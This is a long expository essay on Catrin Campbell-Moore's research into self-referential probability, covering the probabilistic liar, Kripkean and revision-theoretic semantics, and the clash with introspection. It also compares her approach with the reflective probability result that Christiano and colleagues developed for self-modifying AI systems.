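# Catrin Campbell-Moore on self-referential probability and logical uncertainty

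## Sentences that talk about their own probability

Self-referential probability is the probability of a sentence that makes a claim about that same probability. The standard example is the probabilistic liar, π:

π: The probability of π is not at least 1/2.

"Probability" here means a credence, a degree of belief from 0 (complete disbelief) to 1 (certainty). When π is read as a claim about someone's credence, that person's credence in π determines whether π is true. π is false if the credence is 0.8 and true if it is 0.3.

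Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, illustrates the same pattern with a story adapted from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is very bad at pretending. She will therefore get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. Suppose Alice knows all this and also knows what her credence is. If it is 0.3, she can work out that she will get the promotion, so 0.3 is much too low. If she raises it to 0.9, she can work out that she won't get it, so 0.9 is much too high. Every credence open to Alice undermines itself, in the sense that adopting it gives her a reason to have a different one.

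Self-reference does not always rule out an acceptable answer. In another of Campbell-Moore's examples, which comes from the philosopher Jennifer Carr, a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that you will manage a handstand exactly if your credence that you will manage it is at least 1/2. Certainty of success and certainty of failure are both stable, so the puzzle is that there are two acceptable answers, whereas Alice has none.

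Catrin Campbell-Moore studied mathematics and philosophy at Oxford (MMathPhil), then did a doctorate in Munich under Hannes Leitgeb, who suggested the topic. The oral examination was on 28 January 2016. The project, according to the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy's *Dr. Catrin Campbell-Moore* page, was "modifying accounts of the liar to deal with probabilities". The liar is the sentence λ that says of itself that it is not true. After a research fellowship at Corpus Christi College, Cambridge, Campbell-Moore moved to Bristol and is now Senior Lecturer in Philosophy there. The University of Bristol's *Dr Catrin Campbell-Moore* page also lists a Leverhulme Trust fellowship, from September 2019 to August 2022, for a project on undermining beliefs and imprecise probabilities. Campbell-Moore's papers on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, range from theories of truth to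 the beliefs and choices of risk-sensitive agents.

### Why not ban them?

Campbell-Moore thinks the obvious response to π, using a formal language that cannot express it, is too restrictive because of what else such a language would be unable to express.

Any useful language for probability has to allow claims about the probability of probability claims. The philosopher Haim Gaifman took an example from the *New Yorker*, in which a forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, but a 70% chance that later this evening the chance of rain tomorrow will be 80%. Beliefs about other people's beliefs have the same nested form, as when Georgie is certain that Dan's credence in heads is 1/2. Some philosophers regard an agent's credences about their own credences as trivial. Campbell-Moore argues that even these philosophers should want to be able to express such claims, and should then state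 the triviality as an explicit principle.

A hierarchy of languages allows nested probability claims but excludes π. The bottom language cannot talk about probability. The second can describe the probabilities of sentences in the first, the third can describe those of sentences in both, and so on. A probability claim is always at least one level above the sentence it describes, so no sentence can describe its own probability. Alfred Tarski proposed this treatment for truth in response to the liar paradox. But ordinary speakers use one notion of chance for whatever anybody says, not an endless series of chance-0, chance-1 and chance-2. Saul Kripke made the corresponding objection to Tarski's hierarchy of truth predicates.

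Many logicians and game theorists, Robert Aumann among them, instead treat probability as an operator. An operator, like the word "not", goes in front of a sentence to make a longer sentence. "It is at least 70% probable that" can go in front of "it will rain", and then in front of the result, any number of times. There is only one notion of probability, and self-reference does not arise because no sentence can contain itself as a part.

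Both approaches run into difficulty with a harmless-looking sentence:

Artemisa is certain that Chris has some non-extremal degrees of belief.

Artemisa is certain that Chris has a non-extremal degree of belief, meaning that there is some sentence x in which Chris's credence is strictly between 0 and 1. The variable x has to range over every sentence of the language. In a hierarchy, x can range only over sentences at lower levels, but Chris's only non-extremal credence might be in a sentence at a higher level. An operator cannot apply to x, because operators attach to sentences and x stands for an object, so "it is probable that x" is ill-formed in the same way as "not Chris".

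A logician can partly work around the problem for universal claims by replacing "all tautologies have probability 1" with an infinite list of axioms, one for each tautology. This does not help with Chris, because a list with one entry per sentence would make him unsure of everything.

The remaining option is to treat probability as a predicate, an expression like "is prime" that applies to objects. Here the objects are numbers that code sentences, as in Kurt Gödel's work. The claim about Chris becomes ∃x(P(x) > 0 ∧ P(x) < 1), where P is Chris's credence, and Artemisa's certainty applies to the code of that whole formula. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb also use a predicate in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022), though they note that operators are more common in their field.

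One could keep the operator and add a quantifier that ranges over propositions. Campbell-Moore, following work by Volker Halbach and colleagues and by Johannes Stern, argues that this doesn't help if the quantifier is read substitutionally, so that "for some p" is true when replacing p with some actual sentence yields a truth. Such a quantifier can function as a truth predicate, which brings back self-reference.

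### How a predicate brings π with it

A language with a probability predicate and ordinary arithmetic already contains π, by a result called the diagonal lemma. The lemma shows that, for any property the language can express, there is a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Gödel's proof of his incompleteness theorem uses the same construction to obtain a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability.

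The construction goes as follows. Give every formula a code number. Some formulas have a blank in them, and arithmetic is rich enough to describe the operation of filling a blank with a number. Now consider this formula:

The result of filling the blank in formula number __ with that formula's own number does not have probability at least 1/2.

This is itself a formula with a blank, so it has a code number, say k. Put k in the blank. The outcome is a sentence about the result of filling the blank in formula k with k, to the effect that it does not have probability at least 1/2. But filling the blank in formula k with k is exactly how we got the sentence we are now reading. It is about itself, although it contains no word like "this" and no label, only a description that happens to fit it. Arithmetic therefore proves

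π ↔ ¬(P(π) ≥ 1/2).

Removing π would mean giving up the arithmetic or the predicate, and with them the ability to write down Artemisa's belief.

Ordinary speech can produce such sentences by accident. In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) imagines a candidate for prime minister, Smith, who remarks while campaigning that he has no high credence in anything the future prime minister says that day. Smith doesn't know that he will win, so his remark unintentionally applies to itself and behaves much like π. The same words from a losing candidate would not have caused this problem. No rule of grammar could separate the two cases, because the difference depends on how people vote. Kripke made the same point about truth in 1975, writing that "it would be fruitless to look for an intrinsic criterion" that excludes the paradoxical sentences.

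The Smith case seems to me stronger than the technical argument, at least against someone who regards π as a logician's curiosity. Such a person can ignore Gödel codes, but it is harder to refuse to let a formal language represent a politician's remark until the election result is known.

### The clash with introspection

The liar λ leads to contradiction given only the principle that a sentence is true exactly if things are as it describes. An agent with credence 0.3 in π has a lower credence in a true sentence than she might have, which is not contradictory. Deriving a contradiction from π requires two further assumptions about the agent, both of which seem reasonable.

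Probabilism is the view that rational credences obey the axioms of probability. In the simple version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, credences in a set of exclusive and exhaustive possibilities are never negative and sum to 1, and the credence in any proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. Credences of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation break this rule because they sum to 1.05. Campbell-Moore also assumes that the agent is certain of the theorems of arithmetic, so the agent gives the same credence to sentences that arithmetic proves equivalent.

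The other assumption is introspection, the principle that an agent is certain of its own credences. The positive half is that if the agent's credence in a sentence is at least r, the agent is certain that it is at least r. The negative half is that if the credence is not at least r, the agent is certain that it is not.

Write p for the agent's credences, and suppose first that p(π) is at least 1/2.

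1. By positive introspection, the agent is certain of this: p(P(π) ≥ 1/2) = 1.
2. By probabilism, the negation gets credence 0: p(¬(P(π) ≥ 1/2)) = 0.
3. Arithmetic proves that negation equivalent to π, so p(π) = 0, which is not at least 1/2.

Now suppose that p(π) is below 1/2.

1. By negative introspection, the agent is certain of this: p(¬(P(π) ≥ 1/2)) = 1.
2. By the same equivalence, p(π) = 1, which is not below 1/2.

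Those are the only two cases, so no credence in π is possible for an agent who satisfies both assumptions.

Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that rational agents should never believe themselves to be anti-experts, people whose opinions on some matter run opposite to the truth. On this view, Alice should avoid the problem by refusing to believe the story about her boss, however good her evidence for it. Campbell-Moore points out that this advice doesn't help with π, because the equivalence that causes the trouble there is a theorem. And if a rational agent has to cope with being an anti-expert about π, there is less reason to forbid Alice from learning that she is one about her promotion.

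An agent with limited reasoning might avoid the contradiction by being unsure of the theorem, but only until it worked through the proof, which takes a few lines. Such doubt is a case of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about claims whose truth logic or mathematics alone settles, such as whether a particular 200-digit number is prime. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with uncertainty about an unseen coin toss: more thinking can remove logical uncertainty without any new observation, yet standard probability theory leaves no room for it, since a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of every arithmetical truth as of 1 + 1 = 2.

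A more natural reaction is to give up introspection, since real people are often wrong about their own beliefs. Campbell-Moore grants that one might not want to endorse the principle, but considers it a bad feature of the framework that the principle is contradictory. It would be much stranger for arithmetic to prevent even an ideal agent from having perfect self-knowledge than for psychology to prevent real people from having it.

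Weaker introspection principles can also lead to inconsistency. Cieśliński and colleagues start with a deliberately minimal theory, consisting mainly of the axioms for finitely additive probability and a rule that whatever the theory proves has probability 1. The theory becomes inconsistent when they add only the principle that an agent who is certain of something is certain of being certain of it. Their proof uses a close relative of π, a sentence S equivalent to "S does not have probability 1". If S had probability 1, the new principle would give probability 1 to the claim that it does, and hence to the negation of S, which is impossible. So S does not have probability 1. The theory has therefore proved S, which is equivalent to that claim, and the rule then gives S probability 1, a contradiction.

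This argument does not need negative introspection, but it does require the agent to be certain of the consequences of the introspection principle, not merely to conform to it, because the rule covers everything the theory proves. Cieśliński and colleagues note that their result rules out the principle as an axiom, but not a model in which the principle happens to hold. They also show that the converse principle, on which an agent who is certain of being certain of something is certain of it, can be added to the theory without contradiction. They see their findings as fitting Timothy Williamson's view, which he defends on other grounds, that our own mental states are not always accessible to us.

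Michael Caie used the clash between probabilism and introspection as a first argument against probabilism. Paul Christiano and colleagues kept probabilism and settled for approximate introspection. Campbell-Moore keeps the motivation behind introspection but restates the principle using a truth predicate.

Choosing between these responses requires answering the two questions at the center of Campbell-Moore's thesis. The first is what sentences like π mean, which calls for a semantics that settles when each sentence is true. The second is what a rational agent should believe about them. An answer to either question constrains the other. For example, if rationality requires an agent to have credences of a certain kind, a semantics for credence should be able to represent an agent who has them.

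## Two ways to give these sentences a meaning

Campbell-Moore's semantics adapt theories that logicians developed for the liar paradox. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* extends a theory of truth that Saul Kripke published in 1975.

Kripke's theory formalises how someone might work out, step by step, which sentences are true. To evaluate "'0 = 0' is true", one first has to evaluate 0 = 0 by arithmetic. The truth claim then follows at the next stage, and a claim about the truth of that claim follows at the stage after. One cannot begin to evaluate λ, because one would first have to evaluate λ itself, so it never gets a truth value.

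### Evaluating probability claims in stages

A claim about someone's credences depends on how things might be as well as how they are. Campbell-Moore therefore uses a probabilistic modal structure, which is a set of possible worlds. Each world has its own ordinary facts and a probability measure over all the worlds, which represents the agent's credences at that world.

Suppose an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball at random and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. This gives three worlds, one for each colour. In the yellow world the agent knows the colour, so the measure there gives 1 to the yellow world. In the blue and red worlds the agent knows only that the ball isn't yellow, so the measure at each gives 1/2 to the blue world and 1/2 to the red one.

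When probability is an operator, a natural definition of a sentence's probability at a world is the total measure of the worlds where the sentence is true. This works because the sentence inside a probability claim is shorter than the claim, so one can always evaluate it first. If probability is a predicate, the sentence inside can be the claim itself, and this order of evaluation is not always possible. Campbell-Moore's thesis gives a counterexample to the definition with a single world, which the agent is certain of. If π is true there, its probability is 1, so it is false. If π is false, its probability is 0, so it is true. The thesis proves that the definition also fails for every structure with finitely many worlds, and for every structure whose agent satisfies introspection.

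The solution is to evaluate in stages, as Kripke did, and to let a sentence be true, false or undecided at each world. Every sentence starts out undecided. Sentences that mention neither truth nor probability then get their verdicts from the ordinary facts. Two clauses cover the claim that the probability of φ is at least r:

- The claim becomes true at a world if the worlds where φ is already true have a total measure of at least r.
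- The claim becomes false at a world if the worlds where φ is already false have a total measure greater than 1 − r.

The clause for falsity makes the claim false only once it can no longer become true, because the total would stay below r even if φ became true at every undecided world.

For the sentence "the ball is blue", the stages run as follows:

1. The sentence is true in the blue world and false in the other two.
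2. In the blue and red worlds, it becomes true that the probability of blue is 1/2. (This abbreviates two claims: blue has probability at least 1/2, and so does not-blue.)
3. In the same two worlds, it becomes true that the agent is certain that the probability of blue is 1/2, because both measures give all their weight to worlds where that claim is now true.

Some sentences get only a range of probabilities. Suppose the measure at some world gives 1/3 to each of three worlds, and φ is true in one, false in another and undecided in the third. The claim that φ has probability at least 0.3 is true, because the world where φ is true contributes 1/3. The claim is false for 0.7, because the probability can't exceed 2/3, and undecided for 0.5, because it depends on the undecided world. The structure determines only that the probability of φ is between 1/3 and 2/3.

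### What λ and π receive

The procedure never retracts a verdict. Both clauses depend on whether enough worlds already have a verdict of a certain kind, and further verdicts can only add to the total. Further verdicts can't overturn a result of the rule for "or" either. Under that rule, which comes from the logician Stephen Kleene's strong three-valued scheme, "A or B" is true once either part is true, and false once both parts are false. The procedure may run through infinitely many stages, but because the sentences and worlds are fixed, it must eventually reach a stage that adds no new verdicts. At this stage, called a fixed point, "φ is true" always has the same verdict as φ.

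The sentence π can become true only if it is already false in worlds with a total measure above 1/2. It can become false only if it is already true in worlds with a total measure of at least 1/2. If no sentence starts out marked true or false in any world, both totals are zero at the start and neither condition is ever met. The probability of π is then the whole range from 0 to 1, and so is the probability of λ. A sentence that contains λ can still have a single probability. For example, "0 = 0 or λ" is true in every world and has probability 1.

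Campbell-Moore wants to reason about all this in classical logic, where every sentence is either true or false, so the last step is to "close off" the fixed point. A sentence that attributes truth, or says that a probability is at least some number, is then true if the fixed point makes it true and false otherwise. In the resulting model, it is false that π has probability at least 1/2. It is also false that π has probability less than 1/2, because Campbell-Moore defines "less than 1/2" as the positive claim that the negation of π has probability greater than 1/2.

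Closing off has the odd consequence that π and λ both hold in the model. π is equivalent to the negation of "π has probability at least 1/2", and that negation is true in the model. λ holds for the same reason, although the model's truth predicate does not apply to it.

The larger drawback is that the construction conflicts with probabilism. When λ is undecided, "λ or not λ" is undecided too, so it gets the range from 0 to 1, whereas the standard axioms require this logical truth to have probability exactly 1. Campbell-Moore replies that the lower ends of the ranges still form a non-classical probability function suited to Kleene's logic, in which "λ or not λ" is not a logical truth. That defends the construction as a theory of meaning, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks a rational agent should be certain of every classical tautology. An advantage is that a version of introspection stated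 with the truth predicate is consistent, and a version of the Gaifman condition can hold. A variant in the thesis uses sets of probability functions and restores certainty in the tautologies. The 2015 construction does not cover conditional probabilities, and Campbell-Moore doubts that Kleene's scheme can accommodate them.

The 2015 paper also supplies axioms, so one can reason about the semantics without building models. The system, ProbKFC, adds probability to the Kripke–Feferman axioms for truth, along with an axiom that a sentence and its negation are never both true. Some axioms connect truth and probability. For example, "φ has probability at least r" is true exactly when φ has probability at least r. Others make probability additive, in a form that allows for ranges. By a further rule, if the system proves that ψ is true whenever φ is, then ψ is at least as probable as φ.

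Adding the ω-rule makes ProbKFC complete, meaning that it proves exactly the sentences that hold in all the closed-off models built from consistent fixed points. The ω-rule permits the conclusion that every number has a property from the infinitely many premises that 0 has it, 1 has it, 2 has it and so on. This excludes models of arithmetic with extra numbers, which ordinary axioms cannot do. But nobody can write out a proof with infinitely many premises, so the theorem shows that the axioms fit the semantics without giving a practical method for finding everything that follows from them.

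Michael Caie had already extended Kripke's theory to probability in a 2011 dissertation, which Campbell-Moore saw only after writing the paper. Caie's version allows a narrower range of background structures and does not cover inconsistent verdicts.

### Probability as frequency of truth

The revision theory of truth makes every sentence either true or false but lets the truth values change. Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta conceived it independently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, which describes it as one of the main rivals to three-valued theories like Kripke's. The process starts with any hypothesis about which sentences are true. The next hypothesis consists of the sentences that hold when "true" is interpreted according to the previous one, and this step is repeated indefinitely. The sentence "'0 = 0' is true" soon settles down.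 The liar sentence λ switches at every step, because each new hypothesis includes it exactly when the previous one left it out.

A sentence that fails to settle may alternate evenly between true and false, or it may be false only rarely. Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2019), in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, propose to measure this difference by how often a sentence is true along the revision sequence. Leitgeb had done this in 2008 for the finite stages, where the fraction of stages at which the liar is true tends to 1/2.

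However, the finite stages are not enough. For example, one sentence says that "0 = 0" is true, that it is true that it is true, and so on for any number of repetitions. If the first hypothesis is that no sentence is true, only finitely many of these repetitions hold at each finite stage. The sentence is false at every finite stage, so its frequency is 0, although it is plainly correct. It first becomes true at stage ω, the first stage after all the finite ones, where the hypothesis includes everything that has settled by then. Other sentences need still later stages. Leitgeb had left open how to define frequencies for these longer sequences, where one can't just count stages and divide.

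The 2019 solution takes finite samples of stages and works out a sentence's frequency in each sample. An ultrafilter determines which collections of samples count as "enough". If a collection is enough, so is any collection that includes all its samples, and if two collections are enough, so is their overlap. Exactly one of any collection and its complement is enough. A sentence has probability r if, for every margin of error, its frequency is within that margin of r in enough samples. Every sentence has exactly one probability, and these probabilities satisfy the axioms of finitely additive probability. A companion version uses infinitesimals and satisfies a stronger additivity principle.

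With a suitable ultrafilter, this probability satisfies a principle of Leitgeb's called Probabilistic Convention T:

The probability of φ equals the probability that φ is true.

Tarski showed that no classical model can make φ equivalent to "φ is true" for every sentence φ of a language with its own truth predicate. Probabilistic Convention T requires only that the two be equally probable. To guarantee this, Campbell-Moore and colleagues use only samples made up of long unbroken runs of stages. "φ is true" holds at a stage exactly when φ held at the stage before, so over a run of k stages the two sentences' counts differ by at most one. Their frequencies therefore differ by at most 1/k, which approaches zero as the runs get longer.

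Probabilistic Convention T fixes the probability of the liar, λ, at 1/2. Since λ is equivalent to "λ is not true", its probability is 1 minus the probability that λ is true. The convention makes the probability that λ is true equal to the probability of λ, so the probability of λ must equal 1 minus itself, and only 1/2 does. Counting stages gives the same answer, because the liar alternates throughout any unbroken run and so holds at half the stages, give or take half a stage. Limit stages such as ω can't interrupt the alternation partway through a run, because no stage comes immediately before them.

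Other values depend on the choice of ultrafilter. If a sentence switches only at stages 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, its frequency keeps rising to at least 2/3 and falling to at most 1/3, so the sequence doesn't single out one value. One must also choose how to treat early stages. If all stages count equally, the infinitesimal version gives a tiny positive probability to "'0 = 0' is not true", which held only under the arbitrary first hypothesis. Under some rules for limit stages, every sentence eventually falls into a repeating cycle, and Campbell-Moore and colleagues find it most attractive to ignore everything before the cycle starts and weigh the stages of one cycle equally.

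Campbell-Moore and colleagues call these numbers semantic probabilities and distinguish them from credences. They suggest that semantic probabilities might constrain credences, perhaps by requiring an agent who knows a sentence's semantic probability to adopt it as a credence. A sentence about a coin has the same truth value at every stage, so its semantic probability is 0 or 1 however little anyone knows about the coin. The construction covers only sentences about truth, though the paper sketches an extension to π at the end.

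### What to do at limit stages

Campbell-Moore (2019), in *Limits in the Revision Theory*, revises probabilities directly. Following a rule of Leitgeb's, the probability of a sentence at each finite stage is the fraction of earlier stages at which it held. The worked example is a close relative of π, equivalent to "the probability of this sentence is at most 1/2". Starting from probability 0, it develops as follows:

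| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/4 | 3/5 | 3/6 | 4/7 |
| Does it hold? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The probabilities approach 1/2 without settling there, and so do those of π. The usual criterion for limit stages, due to Gupta and Nuel Belnap, preserves only values that have become permanent. No value here becomes permanent, so stage ω could assign the sentence any probability. A sentence's probability could even climb steadily towards 1 and then drop to 0 at ω.

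Campbell-Moore instead proposes that a limit stage should preserve every closed property that has become permanent. A property is closed if a sequence of cases that have it can't converge to a case that lacks it. Having a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 inclusive is closed, but having a probability below 1 is not, since such probabilities can converge to 1. Under this criterion, the example must have probability exactly 1/2 at stage ω. The criterion also ensures that limit stages obey the axioms of finitely additive probability whenever the stages before them do, because obeying those axioms is a closed property.

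If a probability keeps jumping between 0 and 1, the strongest form of the criterion requires the limit to be 0 or 1, although 1/2 might seem a better summary. Another problem is that the count starts again after ω, and the example jumps back to probability 1 at the next stage. Because this happens after every limit stage, the criterion does not guarantee the value 1/2 at ω², the first stage after infinitely many limit stages. Campbell-Moore leans towards ignoring finitely many stages after each limit, which would restore the guarantee.

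Stage ω is not stable either. The example has probability 1/2 at that stage, so it holds, and the next revision raises its probability to 1. The revision approach keeps classical logic and standard probability, but, as Campbell-Moore acknowledges in the thesis, it is hard to identify any one interpretation in the sequence as correct. The Kripkean construction, by contrast, ends in a stable interpretation but gives up standard probability for some sentences. The thesis also develops a revision theory over probabilistic modal structures to represent credences.

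### Axioms without a construction

Cieśliński and colleagues leave open what π means and ask which basic laws a credence predicate should obey. Their minimal theory, RKf, to which they could not add introspection, keeps classical logic and has no truth predicate. They use the finite stages of a revision sequence to prove that RKf has a model over the ordinary natural numbers, and they also prove that it yields no new theorems of pure mathematics. RKf allows every sentence, including π, to have probability 0 or 1, so it does not single out 1/2 as the semantic approach does for the liar.

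A stronger theory, RKσ, adds the Gaifman condition. RKσ is consistent but ω-inconsistent, meaning that for some property, it proves of each particular number that it has the property, but also proves that not every number does. No interpretation over the ordinary natural numbers can make all of these claims true. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction and recommend only RKf as a background theory.

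Even RKf rules out a principle that many philosophers accept, which says that an agent's credence in φ, given that this credence is a, should be a. Bas van Fraassen called it "uncontroversial". Take a sentence S equivalent to "the probability of S is less than 1". Suppose the agent gives some positive probability to the claim that S has probability 1. By the principle, the agent should be certain of S given that claim, but S contradicts the claim. The claim must therefore have probability 0. Since the claim is equivalent to the negation of S, S has probability 1. The theory has thus proved the claim, and its rule that theorems have probability 1 gives the claim probability 1, which contradicts the earlier result that it has probability 0.

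Van Fraassen's better-known principle requires agents to defer in the same way to their own future credences. Cieśliński and colleagues argue that this principle also faces a problem, because an agent who learns nothing new overnight may have the same credences tomorrow as today.

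## Comparison with the probabilistic logic of Christiano and colleagues

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász encountered sentences like π while working on a problem about AI systems that redesign themselves. Suppose a system may replace its own code only after proving that the new version will behave well. The new version will also act on what it proves, so the old version needs some assurance that those proofs lead to true conclusions. Löb's theorem makes this difficult. If a formal system can prove "if this system proves Q, then Q", it can prove Q, so a system that could prove this conditional for every Q could prove anything. A consistent system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems, so each new version would have to rely on weaker mathematics than the one before.

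A system with a truth predicate for its own language could at least state that everything it proves is true, but Tarski's theorem rules out such a predicate. In 2013 Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can have an almost perfectly accurate predicate for its own probabilities. This came out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* calls it a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The result did not solve the problem of self-modification, because that would also have required a computable version of the theory and an account of how an agent could use it.

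### The outer reflection principle

Write p(φ) for the probability that the system actually gives to φ, and P for the symbol with which its language describes those probabilities. The outer reflection principle connects the two. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < p(φ) < b, then p(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

A system that gives rain a probability of 0.7 is therefore certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and likewise for any narrower range around 0.7. It need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7. Requiring such exact certainty for every sentence would bring back the contradiction between probabilism and introspection.

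The principle leaves only one possible value for π:

- If p(π) were above 1/2, the system would be certain that P(π) is above 1/2. It would then be certain that π is false, so p(π) would be 0.
- If p(π) were below 1/2, the system would be certain that P(π) is below 1/2. It would then be certain of π, so p(π) would be 1.

So p(π) is exactly 1/2. Full introspection ruled out this value too, because it would require the system to give probability 1 to P(π) being at least 1/2. The outer reflection principle does not require this, because 1/2 is the endpoint of that range and no open interval around 1/2 fits inside it. The system gives probability 1 to P(π) being within a millionth of 1/2, but only probability 1/2 to P(π) being below 1/2. If the threshold were 0.3 instead, the sentence would get probability 0.3, and the system would give probability 0.3 to P(π) being just below 0.3.

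Someone outside the system who knows that p(π) is exactly 1/2 can work out that π is false. The system lacks this information, and the value would undermine itself if the system had it.

### Why such an assignment exists

Christiano and colleagues proved that some assignment satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. They start with a consistent background theory, such as standard set theory, and consider every assignment that obeys the axioms of probability and gives that theory probability 1. For each such assignment p, they list all the true statements about it of the form "a < P(φ) < b" and collect every assignment q that gives probability 1 to each statement on the list. These statements specify p's values to within any margin, but they may be false of q itself. The proof has to show that some p belongs to its own collection.

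Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists use to show that equilibria exist, guarantees one under these conditions:

- The set of all assignments is convex and compact. Any mixture of two assignments is another assignment, and any infinite sequence of them contains a subsequence that converges to one.
- Every collection is convex, because mixing two assignments that are certain of a list gives another that is certain of it.
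- No collection is empty. If P is interpreted as p, everything on p's list is true, so the assignment that gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood under that interpretation belongs to p's collection.
- Membership survives limits. If p₁, p₂, … converge to p and q₁, q₂, … converge to q, and each qₙ is in the collection of pₙ, then q is in the collection of p.

The last condition depends on the strict inequalities. If p(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does pₙ(φ) for all large enough n. For those n, qₙ assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(φ) lies between a and b, and so does the limit q. If the principle allowed "at most b", the values pₙ(φ) could approach b from above, and the qₙ might never assign probability 1 to the claim that P(φ) is at most b.

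Kakutani's theorem gives no way to find the fixed point. A better proof couldn't supply an algorithm either, because if an assignment of this kind were computable, we could use it to compute a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. We would go through the sentences in order, keeping either the sentence or its negation each time, so that everything kept so far had positive joint probability. Campbell-Moore's Kripkean construction can run through infinitely many stages, so it isn't an algorithm, but it leads from a definite starting point to a particular fixed point.

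### Two repairs of introspection

Campbell-Moore leaves the agent's self-knowledge exact and changes the wording of the principle, following a strategy that Johannes Stern had developed for necessity:

- If it is true that φ has probability at least r, then it is certain that φ has probability at least r.
- If it is true that φ does not have probability at least r, then it is certain that φ does not have probability at least r.

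The words "It is true that" make a difference in the closed-off Kripkean model, though they look redundant. In that model π does not have probability at least 1/2, so the original negative principle would require certainty that it does not, and hence certainty of π. But the truth predicate applies only to sentences that the evaluation procedure has made true, and the procedure left this one undecided, so the reworded principle requires nothing here. Stern's rationale is that a truth predicate is what should be used to move between a sentence and its name, and that principles about other notions should rely on it for this.

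A theorem in the thesis is Campbell-Moore's best reply to the worry that the rewording is just a device for avoiding one contradiction. When probability is an operator, the ordinary introspection principles hold in exactly those arrangements of worlds and measures where the agent is, roughly, certain of having the measure it has. When probability is a predicate, the reworded principles hold in exactly the same arrangements. The thesis also shows how to translate the predicate language into one with a probability operator and a truth predicate, so that "φ has probability at least r" becomes "it is at least r probable that φ is true". Stern takes the corresponding result for necessity to show that the paradoxes reduce to paradoxes of truth.

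The two repairs have different drawbacks. Christiano and colleagues give every sentence a single number and keep all the classical laws of probability, but their principle does not guarantee exact self-knowledge, even about a coin toss. Campbell-Moore's agent can be certain that its credence in heads is exactly 1/2, but its credence in π is only a range from 0 to 1.

In the 2013 draft, as MIRI quotes it, Christiano and colleagues object that a language that leaves sentences undecided has no predicate for being undecided, and that there is no limit to how many sentences are undecided, including many that matter to anyone interested in self-reference. Campbell-Moore's closed-off models partly answer the first complaint, because "neither φ nor its negation is true" holds in them for every undecided φ. The second complaint seems right, at least for the purpose Christiano and colleagues had in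 mind, because a system trying to assess its own reliability learns a good deal from "within a millionth of 1/2" but nothing from a range of 0 to 1.

Campbell-Moore's 2015 paper discusses the result of Christiano and colleagues only briefly. It describes them as computer scientists who believe that self-referential probabilities might have a role in developing AI, and neither endorses nor disputes that belief. Campbell-Moore predicts applications in formal epistemology and the philosophy of science, as those fields adopt more expressive languages. The acknowledgements thank the audience at a MIRI workshop in Oxford, so there was some direct contact. Campbell-Moore's thesis calls the result "interesting" before turning to the truth-predicate alternative. Both works make one serious criticism.

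### The Gaifman condition

The criticism concerns the Gaifman condition, which says that the probability that some number has a property is the limit of the probabilities that one of 0 to n has it:

p(∃x φ(x)) = lim p(φ(0) ∨ φ(1) ∨ … ∨ φ(n)) as n grows.

One would expect this condition to hold if the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Christiano and colleagues' system violates it as badly as possible. An example is a sentence ε equivalent to "the probability of ε is below 1".

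1. Suppose p(ε) is below 1. By outer reflection, the system is certain that P(ε) is below 1. That claim is equivalent to ε, so p(ε) = 1, contrary to the supposition. Hence p(ε) = 1.
2. Since the system is certain of ε, it is certain that P(ε) is below 1. It is therefore certain that there is some positive whole number n for which P(ε) ≤ 1 − 1/n.
3. But p(ε) = 1, which is greater than 1 − 1/n for every particular n. By outer reflection, the system is certain that P(ε) > 1 − 1/n, so it gives probability 0 to P(ε) ≤ 1 − 1/n.

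The system is certain that such a number exists but also certain, for each number, that it isn't the one. An agent whose beliefs about its plans follow this pattern could be certain that it will finish a task some day, and also certain, for each day, that the task will still be unfinished. Campbell-Moore credits the observation to Leitgeb, whose 2012 construction has the same defect at its final stage.

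*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, a post whose result also went into a later draft of the 2013 paper, uses the same sentence to prove a stronger result. Any assignment that obeys the axioms of probability amounts to a distribution over complete descriptions of how things might be, including the values of P. The theorem is that, under outer reflection, the descriptions in which the only numbers are the standard ones (0, 1, 2 and so on) have a total probability of 0. For each n, the descriptions in which P(ε) exceeds 1 − 1/n have a total probability of 1. Countable additivity, which extends the addition rule to infinite sequences of exclusive possibilities, implies that all these conditions hold together with probability 1. The gap between P(ε) and 1 is then positive but smaller than every 1/n, which is possible only if there are extra numbers larger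 than all the standard ones.

The post also shows that one can avoid this conclusion with a measure that is only finitely additive. Such a measure can be spread over standard descriptions alone and still satisfy a version of reflection. I think this redescribes the problem more than it solves it, because every sentence keeps the probability it had, so ε still violates the Gaifman condition.

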